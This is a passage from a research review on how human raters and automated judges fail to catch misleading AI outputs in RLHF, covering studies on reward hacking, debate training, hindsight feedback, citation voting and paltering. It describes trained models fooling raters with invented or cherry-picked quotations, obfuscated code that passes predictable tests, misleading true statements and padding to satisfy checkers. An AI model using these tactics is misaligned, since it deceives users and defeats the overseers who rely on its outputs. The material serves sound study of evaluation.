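The raters could check both the answers and the programs. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test inputs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after training. The researchers had dropped applicants who did badly in a trial, such as those who agreed with every argument.

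For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on earlier human judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other, a general model, was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the problem's two easiest tests. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had written only 2.4 tests per program on average, all of them simple. Passing the two tests correlated with raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49).

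| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more outputs, but correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

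The researchers calculated false positive rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions don't explain the increase. Raters didn't try less hard either. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward, though the programming result, based on only ten programmers, was barely significant (p = 0.049).

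### How the trained models got past the raters

The reading model supported wrong answers with invented quotations both before and after training. Before training, raters often noticed that the quotations were nonsense or unrelated to the answer. After training, the invented quotations fitted the answer better. The model also picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, and raters who looked those up would have found them there.

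The trained model's arguments also became more consistent. In one case, the untrained model switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and a rater noticed at once. The trained model defended its wrong answer throughout. Some of its arguments contained a faulty step that looked like ordinary reasoning. In one about scientific journals, each sentence seemed to follow from the one before, and a rater accepted the logic.

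In programming, the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, although the model had never seen those tests during training. Hidden tests give less protection when they are easy to predict.

The trained model's code was also harder to read. Its incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, and they less often contained the obvious errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Raters who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their tests. For one problem, the untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set of tests and the trained model's passed 33%. The rater found the fault in the untrained model's program by reading it. The trained model's program passed all three tests the rater wrote, so the rater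 wrongly judged it correct.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and their false positive rates rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training itself, caused most of the problem.

The control is less reassuring for the reading task than for programming. The researchers rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right answer, so its explanations were poor and often left raters unsure, which counted as rejection. Part of the low false positive rate therefore came from unconvincing explanations rather than better checking. In programming, raters became more confident and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

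### What the study says about tools

All of the readers had the passage, and all of the programmers could run the code. The study had no comparison group without these tools, so it can't show how much they helped. The false positive rate rose despite them, but raters without them might have done even worse.

Time also limited how much the tools could help. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, which would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read. In three minutes, a reader could look up a quotation or skim for a name but couldn't read the whole passage. The results are weak evidence about raters who have an hour, and the models were small even for 2024.

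The reading task has a more serious problem. The reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could learn which arguments sounded right but not which ones the passage supported. Raters who had the passage took part only after training, so the reading model was never optimised against anyone who could check its arguments.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and reran part of the experiment. They found that the model had also seen only the beginning of each passage during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, that part was too short to determine the answer in 86–88% of cases. A model that can't find the right answer can raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively.

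They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passages. They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. This time accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50% as the reward rose.

The critique attributes the original result entirely to the missing text, but the model or the wording of the prompts must also have mattered. In one of the critique's own tests, the researchers cut the passages again but kept the newer model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward still did not rise at the expense of accuracy. The researchers did not repeat the study with human raters, so it is unknown how often people would have accepted the new model's wrong answers.

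According to the critique, the original researchers replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters often lack information too. That is a reasonable defense of a study about raters who can't check, but the reading results are still weak evidence about raters who can, and their size probably reflects the missing text.

The programming result is more relevant, because the training reward was based on running the programs and the raters ran them too. The selection argument also predicts this result. Wrong programs that failed easy tests received no reward, so the wrong programs that remained mostly passed easy tests, which were the kind the raters wrote.

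The ICLR Blogposts critique found that the training code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the programs to 384 tokens. The missing instructions may help explain why correctness did not improve, and the token limit may have favored dense, unreadable code. The critics did not rerun this experiment and doubted that these flaws caused most of the effect.

### Stronger checks and checks that adapt

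Later experiments used automated judges instead of people and tracked the judges' mistakes throughout training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Scale AI, which supplies training data, trained models to answer medical and science questions. An automated judge scored each answer against a list of criteria, such as whether it mentioned a particular side effect. A panel of three stronger models checked the judge's work but did not influence the training.

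The researchers took the criteria that the judge marked as newly satisfied since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share that the whole panel rejected. With the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so most of the apparent progress by the end was not real. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

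Before training, the weaker judge wrongly credited only 10.3% of medical criteria and the stronger one 4.8%. These figures cover all criteria, not just newly satisfied ones, so they can't be compared directly with the later shares. They still show that a judge that seems tolerable on ordinary answers can be a poor guide to improvement during training.

The result for the stronger judge also limits the selection argument, because a good enough check may keep exploitation at a steady, lower level for the length of a training run. Both judges made nearly the same types of mistake, in proportions that stayed similar throughout. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. More training against the weaker judge mostly produced more mistakes of the same types.

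A developer can also let the check improve along with the model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker, unchanging model as the judge, and used the known answers only to measure the results. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts matched the true answers less and less often.

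In the other version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which was rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution. The judge read the criticism before deciding, and its verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model also kept its peak accuracy, which was 74.7%, slightly above the 72.6% reached with the judge alone and below the 77.3% reached by training on the true answers. The steady accuracy is more useful than the two extra points, because in most jobs that need a judge, nobody knows the true answers, so a developer can't tell when to stop training.

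The critic also exploited the judge's preference for length. In early trials, its criticisms grew longer and longer, and it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, though this cut short some that needed more room. An assistant for human raters might need similar limits if developers train it on how often it changes the rater's mind.

### Feedback after the consequences

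A rater who scores an answer immediately doesn't know what will happen to someone who acts on it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF on immediate ratings, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, an increase of 48%. In a test where the model advised shoppers, it also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true statements arranged to mislead.

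In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution and a chatbot says that a certain model has it. With ordinary feedback, the shopper rates the conversation on the spot and may be delighted. With hindsight, the shopper rates the chatbot after buying the television and learning that it isn't 8K.

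The simulated outcome must not depend on what the chatbot said. If it did, a chatbot that falsely promised 8K could produce a simulation in which the television had 8K, and the false promise would still be rewarded. When the outcome is independent, the chatbot can influence only the shopper's expectations.

The researchers trained one chatbot on immediate feedback and another on hindsight feedback, with a larger language model playing the shopper for both. They then had 200 people each shop with one of the chatbots. Each person had a requirement to meet and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

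| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The true benefit was −1 for buying a product that did not meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one scored 1. On average, people who used the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing.

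Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a developer who collected only those ratings could not have told which one was misleading people. Early ratings had no significant relation to the true benefit for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, but they did for the other chatbot.

Hindsight feedback removed the reward only for false promises that raters could detect from the outcome. Buyers in the human study learned whether their product met the requirement, but not whether a cheaper one would have too. People who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase.

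The method also needs outcomes that someone can simulate well. The researchers had a table showing whether each product had 8K resolution, but the effects of career advice may take years to appear and depend on much else. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with many stages may need more elaborate simulations. People took part only in testing the chatbots, so the study doesn't show how well human raters would use simulated outcomes during training.

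### Rewards for checked facts

A developer can also reward a model directly for facts that a search supports. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Their automated checker searches the web for each claim separately, as the fact-checker of Jain and colleagues does. The original version took about two minutes per answer. They cut this to under five seconds, fast enough to check every answer during training.

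The obvious reward is precision, the share of claims that the search supports, but a model can get perfect precision by making one safe claim. Earlier projects that rewarded precision tended to produce shorter, less detailed answers. One method in this study, training the model to imitate its own most precise answers, did the same. It raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but reduced the average number of supported facts per answer from 23.5 to 17.5.

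For their main experiments, they used a modified formula:

reward = supported claims / (all claims + 1)

The researchers added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this slightly favors longer answers. A single correct claim earns 0.50, and twenty correct claims earn 0.95. This may be why answers became more detailed in these experiments even when precision was the only reward. They also tried separate rewards for the number of supported facts and for relevance. To score relevance, the original, untrained model compared each answer with a reference answer.

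| Reward | Precision | Supported facts per answer | Share of answers preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Precision, relevance and a strong reward for detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The last column shows how often GPT-4o, as an automated judge, preferred the trained model's answer. Training with the reward for precision and detail produced the most precise answers, but GPT-4o preferred them least often. The model had learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked in an early trial who Leon Wildes was, it answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and listed many correct facts about immigration law.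 The checker could confirm all of those facts, but the user learned almost nothing about Wildes.

Adding relevance to the reward largely fixed this while reducing precision only slightly. But it also brought back a judge that reads the answer without looking anything up, so the model can again be rewarded for writing that only seems helpful. About a third of the claims in the final model's answers still lacked support. The researchers also did not have people check the results, which they considered too expensive. They measured the final precision with the original version of the same checker, which was built on different language models. If both versions wrongly accepted a claim, for example because the top search results repeated a popular mistake, it would have counted as correct in both training and the final test.

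Mahmoud and colleagues saw similar side effects with their list of criteria, even with the stronger judge. Strong models preferred the trained model's answers when comparing them using the list, but preferred the original model's answers without it. Most criteria asked whether an answer contained something, so training produced longer answers full of claims. The answers became more complete, but less factually accurate, less relevant and less concise.

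## Records of real rating: annotation rules and public voting sites

Researchers running an experiment can make sure that participants look at the evidence. Irons and colleagues, for example, replaced participants who repeatedly failed to open it. Most raters, however, decide for themselves whether to open a link. The best evidence of how they then judge comes from public voting sites and the written rules of annotation projects.

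### Votes on answers with links

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a public site where people put questions to two unnamed AI systems that can search the web. Both answers include clickable citations. The user can vote for either answer, call a tie or reject both. In seven weeks the site collected about 24,000 conversations from 136 countries, and roughly half of the conversations included a vote.

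The researchers tested whether voters reward citations that back up an answer. They took about 800 conversations and had a language model compare each claim with the page it cited, then label the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Answers with more supporting citations tended to win, but so did answers with more irrelevant citations, by almost the same margin. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

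These results come from a regression that adds one term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(voters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B) + γd))

Here s is the general strength of the model that wrote each answer, and d is A's lead over B on some feature, such as the number of supporting citations. The regression finds the values of s and γ that best fit the votes. If γ is zero, the feature doesn't help predict the votes once the models' strengths are taken into account. If γ is positive, answers with more of the feature won more often than those strengths would suggest.

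The researchers rescaled the differences, so one unit of d is roughly a typical gap between two answers, rather than one citation. When the models are evenly matched, the answer that is one unit ahead wins 57% of the time with a coefficient of either 0.29 or 0.27.

The finding about irrelevant citations is worrying, but the "irrelevant" category included citations to loosely related pages and citations for claims that went only slightly beyond their source. A voter could have opened such a page, found it useful and not minded that it didn't support the sentence. The result for contradicting citations is also weaker than it looks, because the 800 conversations may have contained too few of them to show an effect.

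Voters also favored some types of source. Answers that cited technology sites, blogs or social media were more likely to win, while those that cited Wikipedia were more likely to lose (−0.071). After examining losing answers that cited Wikipedia, Miroyan and colleagues suggest that its articles are often too broad for the question or too old for one about current events. If so, voters were responding to how well the source suited the question and not only to the number of links.

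In a side experiment, users of a general chat site compared a Gemini model that could search the web with the same model without search, and the site hid the citations. The version with search won 143 votes and the version without it won 156, with 245 ties. But users significantly preferred the version with search when they had asked for a simple fact, so part of the benefit of search was apparent to voters from the text alone.

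### Researchers judging scientific answers

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar site for questions about scientific literature, which collected more than 20,000 votes. The first voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. Both models in a comparison received the same retrieved passages, and the site removed bold type, bullet points and other formatting from their answers.

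The researchers had a language model label the citations behind 3,000 votes and merged the irrelevant and contradicting ones into one category. The table compares the two sites. Its percentages show how often an answer one unit ahead on a feature would win if the models were otherwise evenly matched.

| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.29 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
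| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 (57%) | −0.154 (46%), merged with contradicting |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | Merged with irrelevant |
| Number of citations | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| Length of the answer | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |

SciArena's voters rewarded citations that supported the answer and marked answers down for those that didn't. The number of citations hardly mattered.

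In one of the failures that Zhao and colleagues collected from SciArena, a citation looks suitable, and a voter has to read the cited paper's abstract to see that it doesn't support the answer. A user asked whether researchers expand existing partnerships or form new ones in a crisis such as the pandemic. Llama 4 Scout answered that they tend to expand existing ones, and cited a paper. The paper's abstract is about emergency managers preparing for hurricanes, not researchers, and reports that they worked with both existing and new partners.

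A later reanalysis complicates the result for citation counts. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) examined 12,249 SciArena votes and 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a smaller dataset in which 31 annotators who had or were working toward PhDs judged answers. Annotators for both datasets had access to the cited sources. Hou and colleagues analyzed several features together and let their effects vary with the subject, the type of question and the pair of models.

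On SciArena, an answer was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win when its lead in citations was one standard deviation larger, and 1.8 points more likely to win when its lead in citation diversity was one standard deviation larger. In ResearchQA, the effects were in the same directions but larger, at −6.5 and +11.7 points.

SciArena's analysis had found a small positive effect for the number of citations, so the sign of the effect depends on what else the regression includes. Hou and colleagues measured diversity by how evenly an answer spreads its citations over different sources. An answer that cites three papers once each is as diverse as one that cites the same papers three times each, but the second has nine citations instead of three. With diversity held constant, a higher count mostly means more repetition. Experts may find repeated references tiresome without disliking well-sourced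 answers.

ResearchQA's annotators also penalized mismatches between in-text citation markers and the reference list (−10.1 points), such as a "[7]" with no seventh entry. Such a mismatch may be a good sign of carelessness or invention, but annotators can spot it without opening the sources to check whether they support the claims.

Four automated judges, which could not open the sources, did not penalize mismatches to a comparable degree. When the researchers shuffled the words in the titles of an answer's references or changed the years, all four judges became less likely to choose it. Swapping the web addresses so that titles led to the wrong pages, which a person who clicked would notice at once, lowered the judges' preference by only 2 to 4 points.

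### Why the two sites might differ

Expertise may help explain why SciArena's voters penalized poor citations and Search Arena's didn't. A researcher may know a cited paper well enough to spot a false description of it without opening it, much as background knowledge helps people detect lies. Motive may also have mattered, since SciArena recruited and trained its first voters to judge answers, while Search Arena's users came with their own questions and had no duty to check anything.

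The questions also differed. Only 19% of requests on Search Arena were for a simple fact, and many of the others were for recommendations, analysis or creative writing. Someone choosing a laptop may find a link to a good review useful even if it doesn't support the sentence it follows, whereas in a summary of scientific literature, a link that doesn't support its sentence is an error.

SciArena's voters may also have opened more links. Both sites gave people access to the sources, but neither analysis uses records of who opened them. Someone who voted against a badly cited answer could have read the source, known the field or disliked something else about the answer.

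Even the size of the difference is uncertain, because the sites used different language models to label citations and only SciArena combined contradicting and irrelevant citations into one category. The coefficient for that category could be negative even if SciArena's voters disliked contradicting citations but didn't mind irrelevant ones.

Votes alone can't separate these explanations, because the sites differ in all of these ways at once. Citations also tend to come with other qualities. A system that searches more thoroughly may both cite more pages and write a better answer, so the regression will overestimate the effect of citations unless it also accounts for answer quality. Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis correlational for this reason.

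An experiment could show every voter the same answer, replace its supporting links with irrelevant ones for a random half, and record who clicks them. Search Arena did randomize citation style, showing some citations in a standard format and others in the format of the company that made the model. The style made no significant difference to the votes, so the look of the links probably doesn't explain their appeal.

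### What annotation projects permit

Annotation projects can set rules for their raters, while a public site can only offer them links. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA released for training reward models. Over 6,400 annotators took part, with three to five judging each pair. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and software engineering experience to judge code. The project encouraged annotators to check claims with a search engine but banned them from using language models.

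Under the guidelines, annotators should weigh mistakes by importance instead of counting them. Suppose someone asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. An answer that correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city should beat one that names England but gives the right date and city, even though the first has more errors. Annotators skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so the dataset provides little evidence of how well they would check answers in those areas.

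The published comparisons don't show how often annotators searched. Annotators had to explain each choice in writing, but under the guidelines they had to leave out any links they had used for fact-checking. About half of the explanations contain words related to correctness, but an annotator who calls an answer inaccurate may have looked it up or just had a hunch.

The project's method of removing outliers could also discard judgments from annotators who checked a claim. For each pair, it kept only the three judgments that agreed most closely. If four annotators believe an invented statistic and the fifth looks it up, the rule discards the fifth judgment. It also removes careless judgments, which are probably more common, so it may still improve the data overall. But the remaining judgments agree closely partly because the rule selects for agreement, so their agreement does not prove that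 the annotators checked the claims.

*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), a project on reward models for Chinese, handled disagreement differently. Annotators compared five answers to each prompt in overlapping groups of three. If their choices formed a loop, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, an algorithm treated those answers as tied. This removes contradictions from the ranking, but it can't detect an error that every annotator missed, because it checks the choices only against each other and not against the facts.

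*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the annotation rules used by the Chinese company Skywork AI. Annotators had to search the web when checking facts and have a language model run code when checking programs. They could ask leading chatbots for help but could not leave the decision to them. To save time, language models marked many answers as correct or incorrect before annotators read the answers themselves. Jain and colleagues' raters relied too heavily on similar AI verdicts, so the ban on full reliance may be hard to follow in practice.

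Fewer than 20 annotators produced about 2,000 to 3,000 judgments a week over roughly nine months. Each judgment took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Ten seconds is too short to search for a claim and read the result, so for the fastest judgments annotators must have relied on a verdict prepared in advance or on an obvious difference.

Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of their rules. They had the same annotators label three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions, then used each set to improve the same reward model, which started with an average benchmark score of 71.0.

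| What annotators had | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and criteria for judging it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full rules, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

This is the most direct evidence from a working annotation project that tools improve ratings. However, the last row combines search, language models and detailed instructions, so it doesn't show how much any one of them helped. The three sets' scores also differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, more than the gain in the first row. The benchmarks measure how well the reward model ranks answers, not how many false claims the annotators caught.

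A second, similar result is harder to trust. People without language models agreed with the project's verified labels on 81% of objective comparisons, while language models guided by human labels agreed on up to 93%. But the annotators who made the verified labels had used language models themselves, so scoring by agreement with those labels favors any method that makes the same mistakes as the models.

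### The price of checking every step

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work a thorough check can take. The Salesforce project tests automated judges on AI-written solutions to recent math competition problems. Experts, most of them with advanced degrees in math, marked every step of 200 solutions, using the competitions' official solutions as a reference. A step passed only if it was correct and properly justified, and any step that relied on an earlier mistake failed.

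Marking 1,860 steps took more than 500 hours, including three rounds of review. That is about 16 minutes per step and two and a half hours per solution. The time per solution is 30 times Skywork's maximum for a single comparison. The steps were marked for a test set, which needs only a few hundred examples. A company that needs hundreds of thousands of ratings for training could hardly afford to pay for that much time on each one.

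Under the strict marking, more than half of the steps in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. Most solutions began well and went wrong after a few steps, so a rater who read only the opening would have overrated them. The weaker automated judges also overrated the solutions, marking nearly every step as correct.

### When the model supplies the evidence

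Developers can save raters time by having the model find the evidence. OpenAI's WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, searched the web, collected quotations and wrote answers with references. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had raters compare pairs of answers and judge whether the references supported the claims. Raters didn't have to research each question from scratch, which the researchers considered difficult and subjective. People preferred the best version's answers 56% of the time over those of human demonstrators who had used the same browser.

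DeepMind used a similar method for GopherCite, a model that backed each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a document (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply to the question and whether the quotation supported it. GopherCite's answers met both standards for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for longer explanations. When it declined to answer about a third of the questions, those on which its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to 90% and 80%.

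Both teams warned about what these judgments leave out. The GopherCite researchers stressed that a supported claim can still be false. A company's website may say that its tonic cures colds, and an answer that quotes the website is supported even if the tonic does nothing. To judge whether the claim is true, the rater needs to know something about tonics or check evidence beyond the quotation.

The WebGPT paper also warns that a sufficiently capable model would choose sources that people find convincing, even if those sources don't fairly represent the evidence, and it reports early signs of this. Although the sources are written independently of the model, the model selects which ones the rater sees. A rater can therefore confirm that every quotation is accurate and still miss the studies that found the opposite.

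Training against such raters could strengthen this habit, because a convenient source earns the same reward as a representative one. Wen and colleagues' reading model learned to do something similar with sentences from its passages. A rater who searches separately may find what the model left out. HelpSteer3's annotators could do this, and Skywork's had to when they checked facts.

### What the largest developers disclose

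The most detailed public annotation rules come from projects that release their data. The companies behind the leading chatbots publish much less about how their raters work.

Anthropic's system card for its September models lists the jobs it gives to crowd workers but not whether they can search the web, run code or consult another model. OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o update describes its reward signals and expert testers but gives no rules for what a rater may look up. Neither company says how long raters have for each answer. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether raters check answers carefully with good tools or judge them quickly by appearance.

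Published rules would only partly solve this, because raters don't always follow them. Some of OpenAI's contractors had used language models as a shortcut, and HelpSteer3's vendors took several measures to stop annotators from doing the same.

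## Errors that remain when claims can be checked

Even careful raters with good tools accept some wrong answers. Sometimes every statement is true but the answer as a whole misleads. Other answers contain more claims than anyone has time to check, rest on faulty evidence, or concern matters that no available evidence can settle. These errors need different remedies. Extra time helps raters check a long answer, for example, but not a forecast about next year.

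### True statements that mislead

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) uses the word "paltering" for true statements that create a false impression. In an example from the paper, a buyer asks whether a used car has ever had problems. The seller knows that it failed to start twice in the past year, but truthfully answers that it drives smoothly and started last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit.

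One experiment tested how well paltering works on 80 students, who each played a landowner negotiating face to face with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial use, which the buyer always planned, and the students asked directly about the buyer's plans. Some buyers told the truth, and some lied that they would build homes. Others paltered, saying truthfully that they had only ever developed residential property before.

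| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the buyer planned commercial use | Average lowest price sellers would accept | Trust before learning the truth (out of 7) | Honesty rating afterwards (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 4.67 | 5.99 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 5.05 | 2.98 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 4.82 | 2.32 |

Paltering misled almost as many sellers as lying did, and sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until they learned the truth. A seller who had looked up a paltering buyer's past projects would have found the buyer's statement true and could still have drawn the wrong conclusion.

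Francesca Gino co-wrote *Artful Paltering*, and journals later retracted other papers of hers over doubts about their data. On Many Co-Authors' page about the paper, *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors report that she did not collect the data for this experiment, and the fourth did not know.

Language models also write slanted but mostly accurate text when their instructions include a goal. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) wrote 160 scenarios about decisions such as choosing a health plan, each with three favorable and three unfavorable facts. Twelve model configurations summarized the facts twice, once neutrally and once in a role such as an enrollment specialist for a program seeking more families.

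When given a goal, such as selling a plan, the models still included about 99% of the facts on both sides, but they tended to put favorable facts earlier and describe them more warmly. A neutral summary of one plan gave the annual out-of-pocket maximum as $8,900. In the sales version, this became "just $8,900", and the lack of ordinary out-of-network coverage became an "emergency safety net". The model also added that this restriction kept premiums low, which none of the six facts supported. A fact check could catch the claim about premiums, but not the slant in order and wording.

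Two people then compared 50 pairs of summaries with all six facts in front of them, without knowing which version was which. They picked the sales version as more favorable than the evidence warranted in 28 of 50 judgments on the 25 pairs with the largest measured slant, and in 7 of 50 on the 25 pairs with the smallest. People can therefore notice slant when they have all the facts, though raters seldom have them all. Even with the facts, these two people did not single out the sales version in 22 of the 50 judgments on the most slanted pairs.

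### Why fact-by-fact scoring passes such texts

Automated checkers that score an answer one claim at a time, such as Chen and colleagues', don't check how the claims connect. Suppose a manager reports irregularities in a company's accounts, the company dismisses the manager, and auditors then find that money is missing. If an answer gives these events in reverse order, the manager looks like a suspected thief who made accusations after losing the job. All three events happened, so both versions score three out of three.

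Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built the MontageLie benchmark on this idea. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and had a language model split each into events and retell it with the events out of order. They measured how reliably automated evaluators scored correct summaries above reordered ones. Guessing would give 50%. FactScore, which checks one fact at a time, reached 50.5%. The best existing evaluator, GPT-4o-mini judging the whole text at once, reached 64.2%.

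Their remedy, DoveScore, checks the order of events as well as the facts:

order score = 1 − (pairs of events in the wrong order / all pairs of events)

It reached 65.3%, far above FactScore but barely above GPT-4o-mini judging the whole text. The formula gives every pair of events the same weight, which is a weakness. A story with ten events has 45 pairs, so swapping two neighboring events lowers the order score by only about 2%, even if the swap changes who was to blame. The evaluators are also old, and newer models may do better. People checked only the quality of the test material, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often human raters would miss a reordering.

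Models also have difficulty with omissions. *RCMN* (2026) reports that models could often tell how readers would interpret a misleading message but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when that depended on omitted information or outside evidence. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) describes a possible remedy for news previews. The researchers trained a model to compare the impression a preview gives with that of the full context, then edit the headline. This method requires the full context, which a rater may not have.

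### Training can make paltering worse

In the shopping test in *Machine Bullshit*, paltering rose by 57.8% after RLHF. Paltering was also associated with worse decisions, measured on the scale of true benefit from Liang and colleagues' shopping study. Before RLHF, the associated loss was 0.49 for paltering, about as much as for unverified claims (0.58). After RLHF, it was 0.89 for paltering and 0.53 for unverified claims. These are associations in tests of small models, but they fit the idea that training favors errors that are hard to notice.

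Having the model reason before it answers does not reliably help. It increased paltering in *Machine Bullshit*. In *JANUS*, the reasoning versions of some models were more slanted, while those of other models were less slanted.

Telling raters to mark down misleading answers may not work well either, because people disagree about which answers are misleading. In *Machine Bullshit*, people labeled answers for paltering and three related faults, and their agreement was only 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It may help to list the relevant facts and ask, as Giannouris and colleagues did, whether the answer gives a more favorable impression than they warrant. But someone has to compile that list for every answer.

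### More claims than a rater can check

If an answer makes 40 claims, two of them false, and a rater checks five at random, the chance that the rater checks neither false claim is 35/40 × 34/39, or about 76%.

chance of checking at least one false claim = 1 − (35/40 × 34/39) ≈ 24%

The table extends the example to more checks, assuming two and a half minutes per claim. Si and colleagues' participants needed roughly that long even with relevant passages in front of them.

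| Claims checked | Chance of checking at least one false claim | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 12.5 minutes |
| 12 | 52% | 30 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 67.5 minutes |
| 40 | 100% | 100 minutes |

Skywork's annotators spent at most five minutes on each comparison. A rater who checks a false claim may also fail to recognize it as false. If raters recognize three in four of the false claims they check, the chance of catching an error with five checks falls from 24% to 18%.

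Adding raters helps only if the project uses what each one finds. If five raters each check five random claims, there is a 74% chance that at least one checks a false claim, but only a 9% chance that three or more do. A majority vote would usually overrule the rater who found the error. The raters also have to check different claims, because if all five look up the same obvious dates, they learn little more than one rater would.

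Random checks can still discourage false claims during training, because training averages over many ratings. Each false claim in the example has a one-in-eight chance of being checked. If raters recognize every false claim they check, leaving false claims out earns a higher average reward once the penalty for a caught claim is more than seven times the reward for one that isn't caught. This works only if raters choose which claims to check at random, rather than picking the ones that are quickest to look up.

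Raters could instead concentrate on the claims that matter most, such as the dose in an answer about medicine. This is a sensible way to protect users, but it leaves the less important claims almost unchecked. Software has a similar problem. Wen and colleagues found faulty programs that passed every test a rater had written.

### Evidence that is wrong, missing or planted

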